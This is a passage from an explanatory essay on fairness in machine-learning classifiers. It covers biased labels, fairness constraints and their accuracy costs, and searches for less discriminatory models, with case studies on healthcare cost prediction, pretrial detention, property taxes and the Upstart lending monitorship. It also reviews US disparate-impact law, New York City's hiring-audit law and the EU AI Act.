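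Equal opportunity adds the requirement that the true positive rate, measured on the recorded labels, be the same in both groups. A model that rejects everyone in group B must then reject everyone in group A too, which produces 350 disagreements. A model that accepts every qualified person produces only 150, so the best permitted model is the correct one.

With this kind of label bias alone, the theorem holds if

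(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

where r is group B's share of the population, η is the share of people whose true label even the best model gets wrong, and ν is the share of group B's true positives that the assessors marked negative. In the example, r is 0.5, η is 0 and ν is 0.6, so the left side is 0.4. If group B is at most a third of the population and the best model is wrong about fewer than a quarter of people, the condition holds for any ν below 1.

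Equalized odds would not work here. The right model accepts 150 people whom the record marks as negative, all of them in group B, so its recorded false positive rate is 37.5% in group B and zero in group A. Blum and Stangl also consider demographic parity inadequate, though in their clearest counterexample positive cases are missing from the data rather than mislabelled. In the example above, the right model satisfies demographic parity because it selects half of each group.

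The proof assumes equal base rates, equally predictable groups and unlimited data. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends it to other constraints, kinds of bias and data distributions, provided the best model is fair and robust.

The assumption that the assessors' mistakes were random is the most likely to fail in practice. If they marked down graduates of a women's college, a model can use the inputs to predict whom they rejected and match the record exactly. It then accepts every recorded positive in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity without departing from the record, and the constraint leaves the bias unchanged. The selectors at St George's had followed a similar pattern, which is why Franglen could reproduce it.

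### Predicting cost in place of need

Labels can also be correct and still measure the wrong thing. Health systems in the United States use commercial software to choose which patients with complex illnesses get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, which predicted each patient's future health care costs and used them as a stand-in for medical need.

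Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, along with their later diagnoses and costs. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

Black patients in the sample had higher average costs than white patients, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540. But they were also much sicker, with an average of 1.90 active conditions compared with 1.20. That is about $4,400 per condition for Black patients and $6,300 for white patients. The comparison is crude because conditions differ in severity, but it fits the researchers' explanation that unequal access to care holds down spending on Black patients. A model that predicted costs perfectly would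 still underestimate Black patients' needs.

To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. Black patients' share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded after the software made its predictions, so it measures how far the scores departed from need, but a retrained model might not reach 46.5%.

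Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the software as "competently predicting the wrong thing". A model that ranked patients by illness would look less accurate when scored against the cost records, but it would serve the programme's stated purpose better. For an insurer that only wanted to forecast its bills, the loss of accuracy would be real.

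### Why the loss is real when the labels are right

If the labels are correct and measure the right thing, a fairness constraint cannot raise the best achievable accuracy, because it only rules out models. That accuracy stays the same if the most accurate possible model satisfies the constraint. Otherwise, the developer has to choose another model, which cannot be more accurate.

How often the best model is already fair depends on the measure. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) cites a result by Menon and Williamson that maximum accuracy and fairness are compatible only when the label is statistically independent of the protected attribute. Wick and colleagues call this condition "we're all equal", so the two papers disagree more about how often it holds than about the mathematics. Poe and El Mestari (2023) argue that much work on fair machine learning goes wrong because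 researchers don't accept the trade-off between accurate outcomes and similar outcomes for groups as an external fact.

The argument about the best possible model applies less to the models that organisations actually have. A fairness constraint can make a model simpler and so less likely to memorise the training data, which may improve its accuracy on new cases. Better inputs can also raise the highest accuracy that any model could achieve.

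Economists describe the tradeoff with a frontier, the set of models whose fairness or accuracy cannot improve without the other getting worse. A model below the frontier can improve in both. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) studies how closely a developer can approach the frontier with limited data when a single model has to serve two groups. It shows that limited data can raise one group's error and lower the other's even when the overall loss barely changes. A developer who chose a particular balance between the groups may therefore end up with a different one.

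### Methods for narrowing a gap

Developers can intervene before training, during it or afterwards.

Before training, they can reweight the examples, so that errors on some of them count for more. In the example with 150 random rejections, the record for group B shows 100 acceptances and 400 rejections, compared with 250 of each in group A. Blum and Stangl give the weight for each acceptance in group B as

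Z = [1 − p(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − p)]

where p is the true share of positives. With p at 0.5 and ν at 0.6, Z is 4. The 100 acceptances then count as 400, matching the rejections. Among the qualified people in group B, the acceptances now outweigh the rejections by 400 to 150, so training accepts them.

The weights have to fit the kind of bias. Suppose group B has 60 qualified and 180 unqualified people, but two-thirds of the unqualified are missing from the data and assessors have rejected half of the qualified. The data then contain 120 people, 30 of them with a positive label. This is 25%, the same as the true share, so the formula changes nothing, even though half of the qualified people have the wrong label. Equal opportunity can still recover the right model if group A is large enough.

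*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) derives weights by assuming that a hidden set of unbiased labels exists and that biased labellers otherwise tried to be accurate. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examined Wick and colleagues' experiments and found that a standard reweighting method corrected for bias in who was sampled but not for bias in the labels. Reweighting changes how much each recorded label counts, but not the label itself. If a model can reproduce the recorded labels exactly, it makes no errors on them, so no set of weights will push it away from those labels.

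During training, developers can add a penalty for treating groups differently. Wick and colleagues used

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (average probability for group B − average probability for group A)²

where the probability is the model's estimate that a person is positive, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the averages are 0.3 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.04λ. Squaring makes large gaps much more expensive than small ones.

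A developer can calculate the fairness penalty without labels, so it can cover a wider population than the training sample. This helped when the researchers deliberately made positive examples from the protected group rare in the training data. Reweighting and a penalty calculated on the training sample both overcorrected and became unfair to the other group, while a penalty calculated on unlabelled people from the full population kept the two groups' selection rates nearly equal.

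After training, developers can leave the model unchanged and give each group its own threshold. A lender might approve applicants in group A with a score above 0.6 and applicants in group B with a score above 0.5. This works even if a vendor controls the model, but the lender has to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, and the law may forbid using that information.

### The cost in public safety

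Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, worked out what some of these constraints would cost in decisions about whom to jail before trial. They valued a decision rule as

expected violent crimes prevented − c × number of people detained

where c is the harm of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes. This total is highest when the court detains everyone whose risk of violent crime is above c and nobody else, with the same threshold for every group.

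The researchers then proved that the best way to meet each of several fairness constraints is to give each group its own threshold. Demographic parity is the easiest case. If a court has decided to detain 30% of each group, it prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest 30% of each, which amounts to setting a threshold for each group. Different thresholds can lead the court to release a person with a 40% risk while detaining one with a 20% risk, which results in 0.2 more expected crimes than doing the reverse.

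They estimated the size of this effect using ProPublica's data on 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County. They trained their own risk model without race as an input and fixed the share of defendants detained at 30%. The table compares each constraint with a single threshold. A low-risk detainee is someone the single threshold would have released.

| Constraint | Low-risk people among detainees | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
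|---|---|---|
| Same detention rate for each race | 17% | 9% |
| Same false positive rate for each race | 14% | 7% |
| Same detention rate among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

The increases are relative to the number of violent crimes under the single threshold, not percentage points. Because the number of detainees is fixed, detaining fewer people who would have committed a violent crime means detaining more who would not. Equalizing false positive rates would therefore spread needless detention more evenly but increase the total amount.

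The single threshold also had a large drawback: it detained Black defendants at more than twice the rate of white defendants (40% versus 18%). Among defendants who committed no violent crime, the rates were 32% and 14%.

Some of the measured cost may be only apparent, because the labels record arrests rather than crimes. But Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite research in which the racial mix of people arrested for violence matched that of the offenders victims described. That makes a real cost plausible, though the exact percentages are uncertain.

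A court that keeps the single threshold can still reduce the harm. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest supervising some high-risk defendants in the community instead of jailing them, or raising the threshold so that the court detains fewer people of every race.

### Measurements of the loss

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020), Rodolfa and colleagues challenged the common belief that a trade-off between fairness and accuracy is unavoidable in public policy work. They also stressed that fairness depends on how officials act on predictions as well as on the predictions themselves.

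More recent measurements vary widely. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested group thresholds in eight evaluations from areas such as lending, health care, education and criminal justice. The software chose thresholds to equalize the rate of positive predictions across groups. Accuracy figures are available for five of the evaluations, and the table gives some of the results in percentage points.

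| Prediction and type of model | Gap between groups, before and after | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam, random forest | 33.6, 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Passing the bar exam, logistic regression | 32.9, 1.0 | 14.8 |
| Passing the bar exam, gradient boosting | 34.2, 1.4 | 15.9 |
| Student grades in maths, gradient boosting | 23.7, 21.5 | 7.6 |
| Student grades in maths, random forest | 23.5, 36.3 | 7.6 |

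The smallest and largest accuracy losses both come from the bar exam data, where the three models closed almost the same gap. On the health care use data, the losses were between 7.1 and 13.3 points. On the COMPAS and census income data, they were at most 3.5 points, and one COMPAS model became slightly more accurate.

The larger losses probably overstate how much fairness reduces accuracy. The original models used the software's default threshold, while the adjusted ones used thresholds that maximised balanced accuracy, which averages the share of positives and the share of negatives that a model gets right. Suppose 90 of 100 students pass an exam. A model that predicts a pass for everyone is 90% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%. A model that is right about 75% of those who pass and 75% of those who fail scores 75% on both measures. Switching to the second model would lower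 accuracy by 15 points even without a fairness constraint. Narla acknowledges that the reported losses include the effect of this change of objective, but did not run the comparison that would separate it from the effect of the fairness constraint. The random forest's one-point loss is therefore more informative than the others, since it shows that a gap can be greatly reduced with little loss of accuracy.

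The method can also fail to make a model fairer. In three of the four cases where the gap started below five points, the thresholds widened it. The random forest for maths grades became less accurate and less fair because the software chose its thresholds on the forest's training records, which the forest had learned almost perfectly. With thresholds chosen on separate records, the forest's gap fell to 0.7 points.

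Very small groups distorted the COMPAS results. The test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and the software measured the gap between the highest and lowest groups whatever their size. For logistic regression, the gap appeared to grow from 54.5 to 71.4 points. Among groups of at least 30 people, it fell from 38.5 to 18.7 points.

### Property taxes, where both goals improved

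American counties tax homes in proportion to their estimated value, and the estimates tend to be too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones. One cause is a lack of information. If an assessor knows almost nothing about two homes worth $100,000 and $300,000, the safest guess for each is $200,000. The owner of the cheaper home then pays tax on twice its value, while the other owner pays tax on two-thirds of theirs. If better information brings the estimates to $130,000 and $270,000, they become more accurate and fairer.

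Smith, Harvey and colleagues (*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, 2026) tested whether making a model fairer makes it less accurate, using 26 million property sales from 2,844 counties. Fairness in their study means taxing cheap and expensive homes at the same rate, which differs from treating racial groups equally. They trained a model for each county on three property characteristics, then added up to 12 more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those 908.

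A very simple model is easy to improve, so the researchers also started from the counties' existing assessments. They added neighbourhood census data, such as income, education and unemployment, but not race. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties. Both improved in 229 of those, and one improved at the expense of the other in the remaining nine. Most counties therefore showed no clear gain. Neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black received lower assessments on average, though this does not show how individual Black homeowners would fare.

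These results are consistent with the argument that a constraint cannot improve the best model. Smith and colleagues reduced the errors that made the tax unfair by adding information, not a constraint, to assessments that were far from the best possible.

More accuracy does not always bring more fairness, even in property tax. Owners of expensive homes appeal their assessments more often. In Cook County, Illinois, owners in the top fifth by sale price appealed at four times the rate of those in the bottom fifth. Successful appeals correct real errors, but mostly for richer owners, so assessments can become more accurate overall while the tax becomes less fair.

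### The levelling-down objection

The census data made assessments more accurate across the whole range of house prices. Some other ways of closing a gap make one group worse off without helping anyone in the other, which philosophers call levelling down. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that fairness methods often do this.

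Suppose a screening model detects 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. Engineers who cannot improve detection in the second group can still satisfy equal opportunity by raising the first group's threshold until the model detects only 70% of cancers there too. Nobody in the second group benefits. Some healthy people in the first group avoid a false alarm, but few would consider that a good reason to miss the extra cancers. Mittelstadt and colleagues would rather set a minimum acceptable performance for every group and improve performance for the groups that fall below it.

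In Narla's lending results, a model initially flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter as likely to default 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. After the adjustment, the rates were nearly equal, at about 40% in every income group. The model had previously flagged under 4% of borrowers, and only 20% actually defaulted. If a flag meant a refusal, the adjustment would have equalized the rates by refusing far more people, including many poor borrowers. But the fairness constraint may not be the main cause of the increase, because the change to balanced accuracy also tends to make a model flag more people when defaults are uncommon.

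Biased labels make levelling down more tempting. In the first example, where 100 qualified people from group B were wrongly rejected, a developer could equalise selection rates by accepting all 250 qualified people in each group, or by accepting only 150 from each and rejecting 100 qualified people from group A. Both models score 90% against the record, although the first classifies everyone correctly and the second only 80% of people. If group A were smaller than group B, the second model would score higher against the record.

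The objection is weaker when the number of places is fixed. If an employer has 50 interviews to offer, any taken from one group go to another, so somebody gains. The same is true of a court that detains a fixed share of defendants, although Corbett-Davies and colleagues' figures show that the total harm can still rise.

Some philosophers, such as Larry Temkin, accept that levelling down is usually wrong overall but deny that this discredits equality. They hold that equality is one value among several, so a change can increase equality while making things worse in ways that matter more. This view answers the claim that equality has no value in itself, but it does not justify making a classifier miss more cancers just to equalize results.

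Whether levelling down is necessary also depends on the data. In Fallah and colleagues' model, a single predictor serves two groups, and the version that gives them equal errors usually lies between the best one for each group. Moving towards equality from either group's best version reduces errors for the group that was doing worse. But if one group is harder to predict whichever model the developer chooses, equal errors would require a model that is worse for both groups than another available model. Better data about the harder group could reduce its errors without harming the other, but collecting it takes time and money. Lowering that group's threshold is quicker and would detect more of its cancers, but would also cause more false alarms among its healthy members.

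## How a fairer, less accurate model is chosen, and what the law asks

To choose a fairer model, a developer needs at least two candidates and evidence besides accuracy, which can come from explanations or from measured gaps between groups. In the United States, a company may lose a discrimination case if a fairer model would have served the company's purpose.

### Choosing between two models by their explanations

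In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations could help people pick the better of two classifiers when the worse one had the higher accuracy. One was their classifier for posts about Christianity and atheism, which relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting". The other was trained on the same posts after the researchers had deleted many of these words. To test how well each model recognised the subject itself, they collected 819 new web pages on Christianity and 819 on atheism.

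| Model | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The participants knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts. They compared the two models' explanations for six posts, with at most six words highlighted in each, and said which model would do better in the real world. When LIME chose the words and a program chose a varied set of posts, Ribeiro and colleagues found that 89% picked the cleaned model, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

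In a second experiment, participants marked words for the worse model to ignore. They spent an average of 3.6 minutes per round, and after three rounds the retrained models did better on the new web pages. A third experiment used a classifier that the researchers had deliberately trained to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted it after seeing ten predictions, but only three did after seeing explanations for the same pictures.

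These cases were easy because "Posting" obviously has nothing to do with religion. A proxy such as a women's college is harder to judge, and in Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment, explanations did not help people spot a proxy.

The participants who chose the cleaned model also gave up nothing of value, since it was more accurate on new pages. Ribeiro and colleagues did consider a real sacrifice in a shorter paper, where they suggested that a website might prefer a less accurate recommendation model if it placed less weight on signs of clickbait, which can drive users away. An employer might reject a model that penalises career breaks for similar reasons. But the employer can't learn from an explanation how much the gap between men and women would shrink, so it also has to measure that.

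### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

*Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) examines what follows when equally accurate models differ in their predictions or in how they reach them. For example, 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply for a course, and 250 in each group are qualified. One model accepts 50 unqualified people from A and rejects 100 qualified people from B. Another accepts 35 unqualified people and rejects 40 qualified people in each group. Each model makes 150 errors, so both are 85% accurate. The first accepts 60% of A and 30% of B, while the second accepts 49% of each.

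Such differences can come from the choice of inputs, the sample of training records or the random numbers that set a model's starting weights. Black and colleagues show that models converge as they approach the best possible predictor, since there is generally only one. In practice, most models are far from that point. The flexible models that fit the data best can change a lot when the training changes slightly, so better models may disagree more about individual people.

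Multiplicity also weakens explanations as evidence of fairness. Black and colleagues cite two credit models that make the same prediction for every applicant in the data, even though explanations of one model point to gender and explanations of the other point to income and tax payments. A bank that replaced the first model with the second would have a more acceptable explanation but would still refuse the same applicants.

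Because of multiplicity, a rejected applicant might have been accepted by another, equally accurate model. In that case, the model's accuracy does not justify the refusal. Choosing the model with the smaller gap at least gives the organisation a reason for its choice, though some individuals will still be worse off.

### Searching for a fairer model

A typical search has five steps.

1. Choose a fairness measure, and decide how much accuracy to give up. Making both decisions before seeing any results prevents the developer from adjusting them to suit a favourite model.
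2. Divide the records into three sets, for training, comparing and final testing.
3. Train many models, varying the inputs, the training sample, the settings or the type of model.
4. Keep each model h that is accurate enough on the comparison set:

accuracy(h) ≥ accuracy of the best model − margin

5. Rank the remaining models by the fairness measure, and check the winner on the final test set.

Suppose a developer is willing to give up one percentage point of accuracy.

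| Model | Accuracy | Gap between groups, comparison set | Gap between groups, final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85.0% | 14 points | 13 points |
| B | 84.6% | 9 points | 10 points |
| C | 84.2% | 6 points | 9 points |
| D | 81.0% | 2 points | Not tested |

Model D falls outside the margin. Among the others, C has the smallest gap. The final test puts that gap at 9 points rather than 6, which is still an improvement on A. If the developer then picked the model that did best on the final test, the test set would become another comparison set, and the developer would need new records to get an unbiased figure.

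A model chosen because it has the smallest measured gap between groups usually looks fairer than it is. With 1,250 people in each group and approval rates near 50%, the measured gap in approval rates has a standard error of about 2 points. If 100 models all had a true gap of 10 points and their measurement errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would typically be about 5 points. On fresh data, that model's gap would be about 10 points. In practice, the developer compares the models on the same people, so they share some of their errors and the chosen model's gap is usually understated by less.

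In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) measured how well a simple search works on fresh data. They trained 10,000 similar models by each of two methods, using random resamples of the training records in one and different random starting points in the other. They then drew up to 100 of these models at random, picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of records, and measured its gap on another set. They repeated the draw 2,000 times.

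The table gives results for the Adult census data. The changes are in percentage points, relative to the average model in the search. Utility is the true positive rate minus a weighted false positive rate.

| Type of model and search | Change in gap | Change in utility | How often the search picked the fairest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampling | −4.5 | −1.1 | 73% |
| Logistic regression, resampling | −1.7 | −1.9 | 64% |
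| Random forest, resampling | −1.0 | +1.2 | 37% |
| Random forest, new starting points | −0.6 | +1.3 | 30% |

All four searches reliably reduced the gap, and both random forest searches also increased utility. Logistic regression lost more utility than it gained in fairness, which is unsurprising because the search was based only on the gap. An accuracy margin would have limited that loss.

On a smaller set of German credit records, none of the searches reliably reduced the gap. They picked the fairest model between 0.4% and 1.8% of the time, about as often as a random choice among 100 models would. The models for these records had very small gaps to begin with, so there was little to reduce.

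Even a careful developer will therefore sometimes reject a model that later turns out to be fairer than the one they chose. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts may be wrong to adopt some legal scholars' proposal to penalise companies for this. Such penalties could leave a company that searched for a fairer model worse off than one that never looked.

### What a search cannot settle

Laufer and colleagues worked out when a company could correctly argue that its model is too accurate for a fairer one to match. Suppose two groups of 500 people apply for loans, and 60% of one group and 40% of the other would repay. A perfect model would approve only those who would repay, so the groups' approval rates would differ by 20 points. Rejecting 100 applicants from the first group who would repay would close that gap and lower accuracy to 90%. So for any model that is at most 90% accurate, some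 rule with equal approval rates is at least as accurate. Few real lending models are accurate enough for the company's argument to work.

But the rule in this example uses the true answers to decide whom to reject, and no lender has those in advance. A rule that exists in theory may therefore be impossible to learn from real inputs. Laufer and colleagues make the same distinction.

They also proved that finding the least discriminatory model can require an impractical amount of computation, even for a company that knows exactly how likely each type of applicant is to succeed. But under the same generous assumption, the company can efficiently find a model that is nearly as good. The difficulty of finding the best model is therefore a weak reason not to look for a less discriminatory one.

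A claimant who has seen a company's old records and its recent decisions can build a rule that accepts exactly the successful people in the old records and everyone in the recent ones. This rule is absurd, but it is perfectly accurate on the old records and shows no gap between groups on the recent ones. Less obvious versions are harder to spot, and a court has no unseen records to test them on.

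Laufer and colleagues would therefore ask whether a proposed alternative can reasonably be expected to work on new people, partly by considering how complex it is. They would require the alternative to be at least as accurate as the original model and to have a significantly smaller gap. A fairer model that is predictably less accurate would not qualify under this definition.

Judging a company in hindsight can also be unfair. Two models may look equally fair during development, and the one the company picks may produce the larger gap among real applicants. Laufer and colleagues would judge past conduct by the records available at the time, but they see a case for using the new records when a court decides which model the company should use in the future.

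### Comparing types of model for mortgages

Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose comparing different types of model before improving any of them. They tried five common types on American mortgage applications from 2021. To compare the results, they imagined a single lender that approved the applicants with the best predictions until it had lent a billion dollars.

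The random forest was the most accurate type of model, with a median accuracy of just over 67%, when the models did not use race, sex or the neighbourhood's minority population. A random forest without race as an input produced the highest expected loan value, but it denied more Black applicants than most other models. Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the inputs as independent, had the lowest denial rate for Black applicants when it used race, but it was the least accurate type without demographic inputs. Including race generally raised the expected loan value and often reduced denials of Black applicants, but an American lender can't lawfully use race as an input.

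The ranking also depended on the fairness measure. Between white and Black applicants, the random forest had a 43-point difference in false positive rates, compared with 4 points for a model that copies the decisions on the five most similar applications. But the random forest had the smaller difference in predictive parity, at 3 points compared with 19. The published column for equalized odds is unreliable because it repeats the figures for equal opportunity instead of averaging two differences as its definition requires.

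The main weakness is that Samad and colleagues assume every approved applicant would repay and every denied applicant would default. A model that copied discriminatory denials would therefore look accurate and profitable. Comparing types of model is a sensible way to start a search for a fairer model and takes little effort, but a lender would need repayment records to decide which one to use.

### The American test for disparate impact

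Disparate-impact law applies to rules that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group, and a claimant does not have to prove intent to discriminate. The claimant must first show that a practice, such as using a credit model, disproportionately disadvantages the group. The company can then defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. The claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would also serve that need.

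Courts and agencies have disagreed about how well a less discriminatory alternative must serve the company's interests. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (Relman Colfax, 2022) reviews the standards they have used. Some courts have required an "equally effective" alternative, though one explained that this meant comparable, not identical. In 2013, the federal housing department declined to adopt that phrase and required only that another practice could serve the company's interests. The official commentary on lending rules used an intermediate standard, based on whether the company's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by means with less disparate impact. Relman Colfax knew of no ruling on a dispute over two versions of a machine learning model.

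Claimants rarely have the data to build a competing model. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue that a company defending a model with a disparate impact should have to show that it made a reasonable search for alternatives before using the model. They also want new regulations to require companies to search for fairer models and adopt them.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues for this duty on the ground that fairer alternatives exist in nearly all cases where an algorithm has a disparate impact. Laufer and colleagues' experiments support a more cautious claim, since their searches found reliable improvements in one dataset and none in the other. A duty to search reasonably would still make sense, because it does not require the search to succeed.

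### Upstart and the size of the margin

Upstart, an American lending platform, uses models that predict default and early repayment partly from borrowers' education. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that people who had attended universities serving mainly minority students were charged more than similar borrowers. Upstart disputed the findings. That December, the company, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund appointed Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, as an independent monitor.

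Upstart had already switched from grouping universities by their students' entrance test scores to grouping them by their graduates' average incomes. It also adjusted the incomes for universities where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group, so that these universities had the same average as the others.

The monitor found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, although its method could not rule out proxies formed by combinations of inputs. But the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants. The monitor treated a ratio below 90% as a reason to look for alternative models, a stricter threshold than the 80% in the four-fifths rule.

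The monitor searched for alternatives by removing different combinations of inputs, changing the training settings and retraining the model. It would not recommend a model that created a significant new gap for another protected group or significantly worsened an existing one. One alternative reduced the gap for Black applicants and would probably have met the monitor's standards. But by then Upstart had replaced the model under review, so the parties argued about how to judge future alternatives.

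The monitor proposed basing the accuracy a fairer model could lose on the uncertainty in the current model's measured error. Upstart's procedure measures a model's error on several parts of its data and averages the results. The monitor calculated that, with five parts, the current model's average had a standard error of 10 points on Upstart's confidential error scale, so it proposed accepting a fairer model if its average error was no more than 10 points higher. It reasoned that Upstart had already accepted this much uncertainty when it adopted the current model.

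Upstart replied that the right measure was the difference between the two models on the same data, and that the monitor's approach would make its predictions unacceptably inaccurate. It also said that accuracy mattered more to it than to an ordinary bank, because Upstart depended on money from lenders and investors.

An invented example shows how the two methods can disagree. The current model's errors on five parts of the data are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and the alternative's are 483, 494, 505, 514 and 524. The averages are 500 and 504, and the current model's average has a standard error of about 7, so the monitor would accept the alternative. Upstart's method would show a clear difference, because the alternative is worse on all five parts.

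Upstart's method is better for detecting a difference, since data that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other. But even a certain difference can be too small to matter, and Upstart typically ignored improvements of less than one point when it updated its model. The monitor's margin doesn't measure how much money lenders would lose from errors either. With 15 measurements instead of five, it would have fallen from 10 points to about 5 without any change in the business. It seems better to base a margin on an estimate of lenders' losses. The monitor tried to estimate business effects, with mixed results.

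Some lenders base the margin on how large a drop in performance they would tolerate in a model they already use. If they would keep using a model after its performance had fallen by 5%, they also accept a fairer model that performs up to 5% worse. This is a reasonable test of whether a lender is sincere about fairness, because a lender that accepts such a drop for convenience has little reason to reject it when it makes the model fairer.

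The monitor also checked whether a small loss in performance would persist on later loans. A simplified version of the alternative was 8.9 points worse than the comparison model on loans from the same period as the training data, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. It did better than the comparison model on two of five parts of the later data. However, the monitor had used some of the later records to decide which inputs to remove, which may have favoured the alternative.

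The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement on the margin. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including a search for alternatives whenever a group's approval rate fell below 90% of the comparison group's. Upstart had also developed its own method for reducing gaps, but planned to use it mainly when the ratio was below 80%. The monitor did not verify that this method worked.

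Relman Colfax accepted that a court might agree with Upstart, but warned that companies would rarely adopt an alternative if it had to match the current model exactly. The current model has an advantage because its developers optimised it for the measure used to compare the two.

Upstart's independent monitor found somewhat higher interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but the differences were below its threshold for further investigation. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse and Offers Guidance* (2024) misreports this as a finding of no pricing disparities.

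### Federal retreat and the states' answer

In April 2025, Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to begin repealing regulations that supported them. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed changing its lending regulation, taking the view that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

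An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers and tenants can still sue over disparate impact even if federal agencies don't help them. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it too. Borrowers are in a weaker position because, as Black and colleagues noted in 2022, disparate impact is not written directly into the credit statute, so claims have relied on official guidance about what the statute means.

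In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general defended these protections in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They argue that disparate-impact liability is constitutional and that neither the President nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress. The guidance creates no new rights or duties, but companies in those states have reason to expect continued enforcement.

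Supporters say that disparate-impact law removes barriers that serve no good purpose, and exposes disguised or unconscious prejudice that a claimant could not prove directly. The law is especially important for classifiers, because a model has no motives and its developers may not have intended the harm. A law that covered only intentional discrimination would therefore miss many biased models.

Critics, including the administration that issued the executive order, argue that the law pushes companies to think about race and balance their numbers even when they have treated everyone alike. A gap may also reflect differences in schooling or wealth that the company did not cause. Supporters can answer that a gap alone is not unlawful, since the company may justify its practice and the claimant must identify a workable alternative. But the critics are right that this defence is uncertain. A company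 that cannot predict what a court will accept may narrow a justified gap to avoid a lawsuit. Clearer rules on how much loss of accuracy is acceptable would reduce that pressure.

### The risk of choosing a model by race or sex

A developer needs data on race or sex to measure a gap between groups, and the legal risk depends on how the developer then uses that data. American lenders may not use these traits as inputs. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores or set different cut-offs by race or sex. Employers in the United States therefore may not use fairness methods that give each group its own threshold on an employment test.

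Choosing among models that all ignore race is safer, but the law is less settled. Black and colleagues describe the legal scholar Pauline Kim's argument that such a choice needs no special justification. If several models are equally accurate, none is the "correct" one, and nobody is entitled to the model that would have favoured them. This argument is weaker when the chosen model is less accurate, because a rejected applicant can argue that the company would otherwise have used the most accurate one.

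Timing may also matter. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Court said the city needed strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact, but that an employer may consider how to design a fair test before anyone takes it. By analogy, a company is probably safer comparing models during development than replacing one after seeing who was rejected. The Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious college admissions gives challengers another argument, though that case concerned decisions about individual applicants, not the choice of a model.

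### Audits in New York City and rules in the European Union

New York City has enforced its law on hiring software, Local Law 144, since July 2023. An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary that compares selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups' rates and doesn't require employers to look for fairer alternatives. An employer can comply even if the summary shows a large gap, although the figures might help someone bring a discrimination claim.

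The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring, university admissions and public benefits. Developers of these systems must check the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to prevent and reduce those biases. They may process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose when it is strictly necessary and they apply safeguards. This could help auditors who, as Lenders and Calders found, often don't know people's race or sex.

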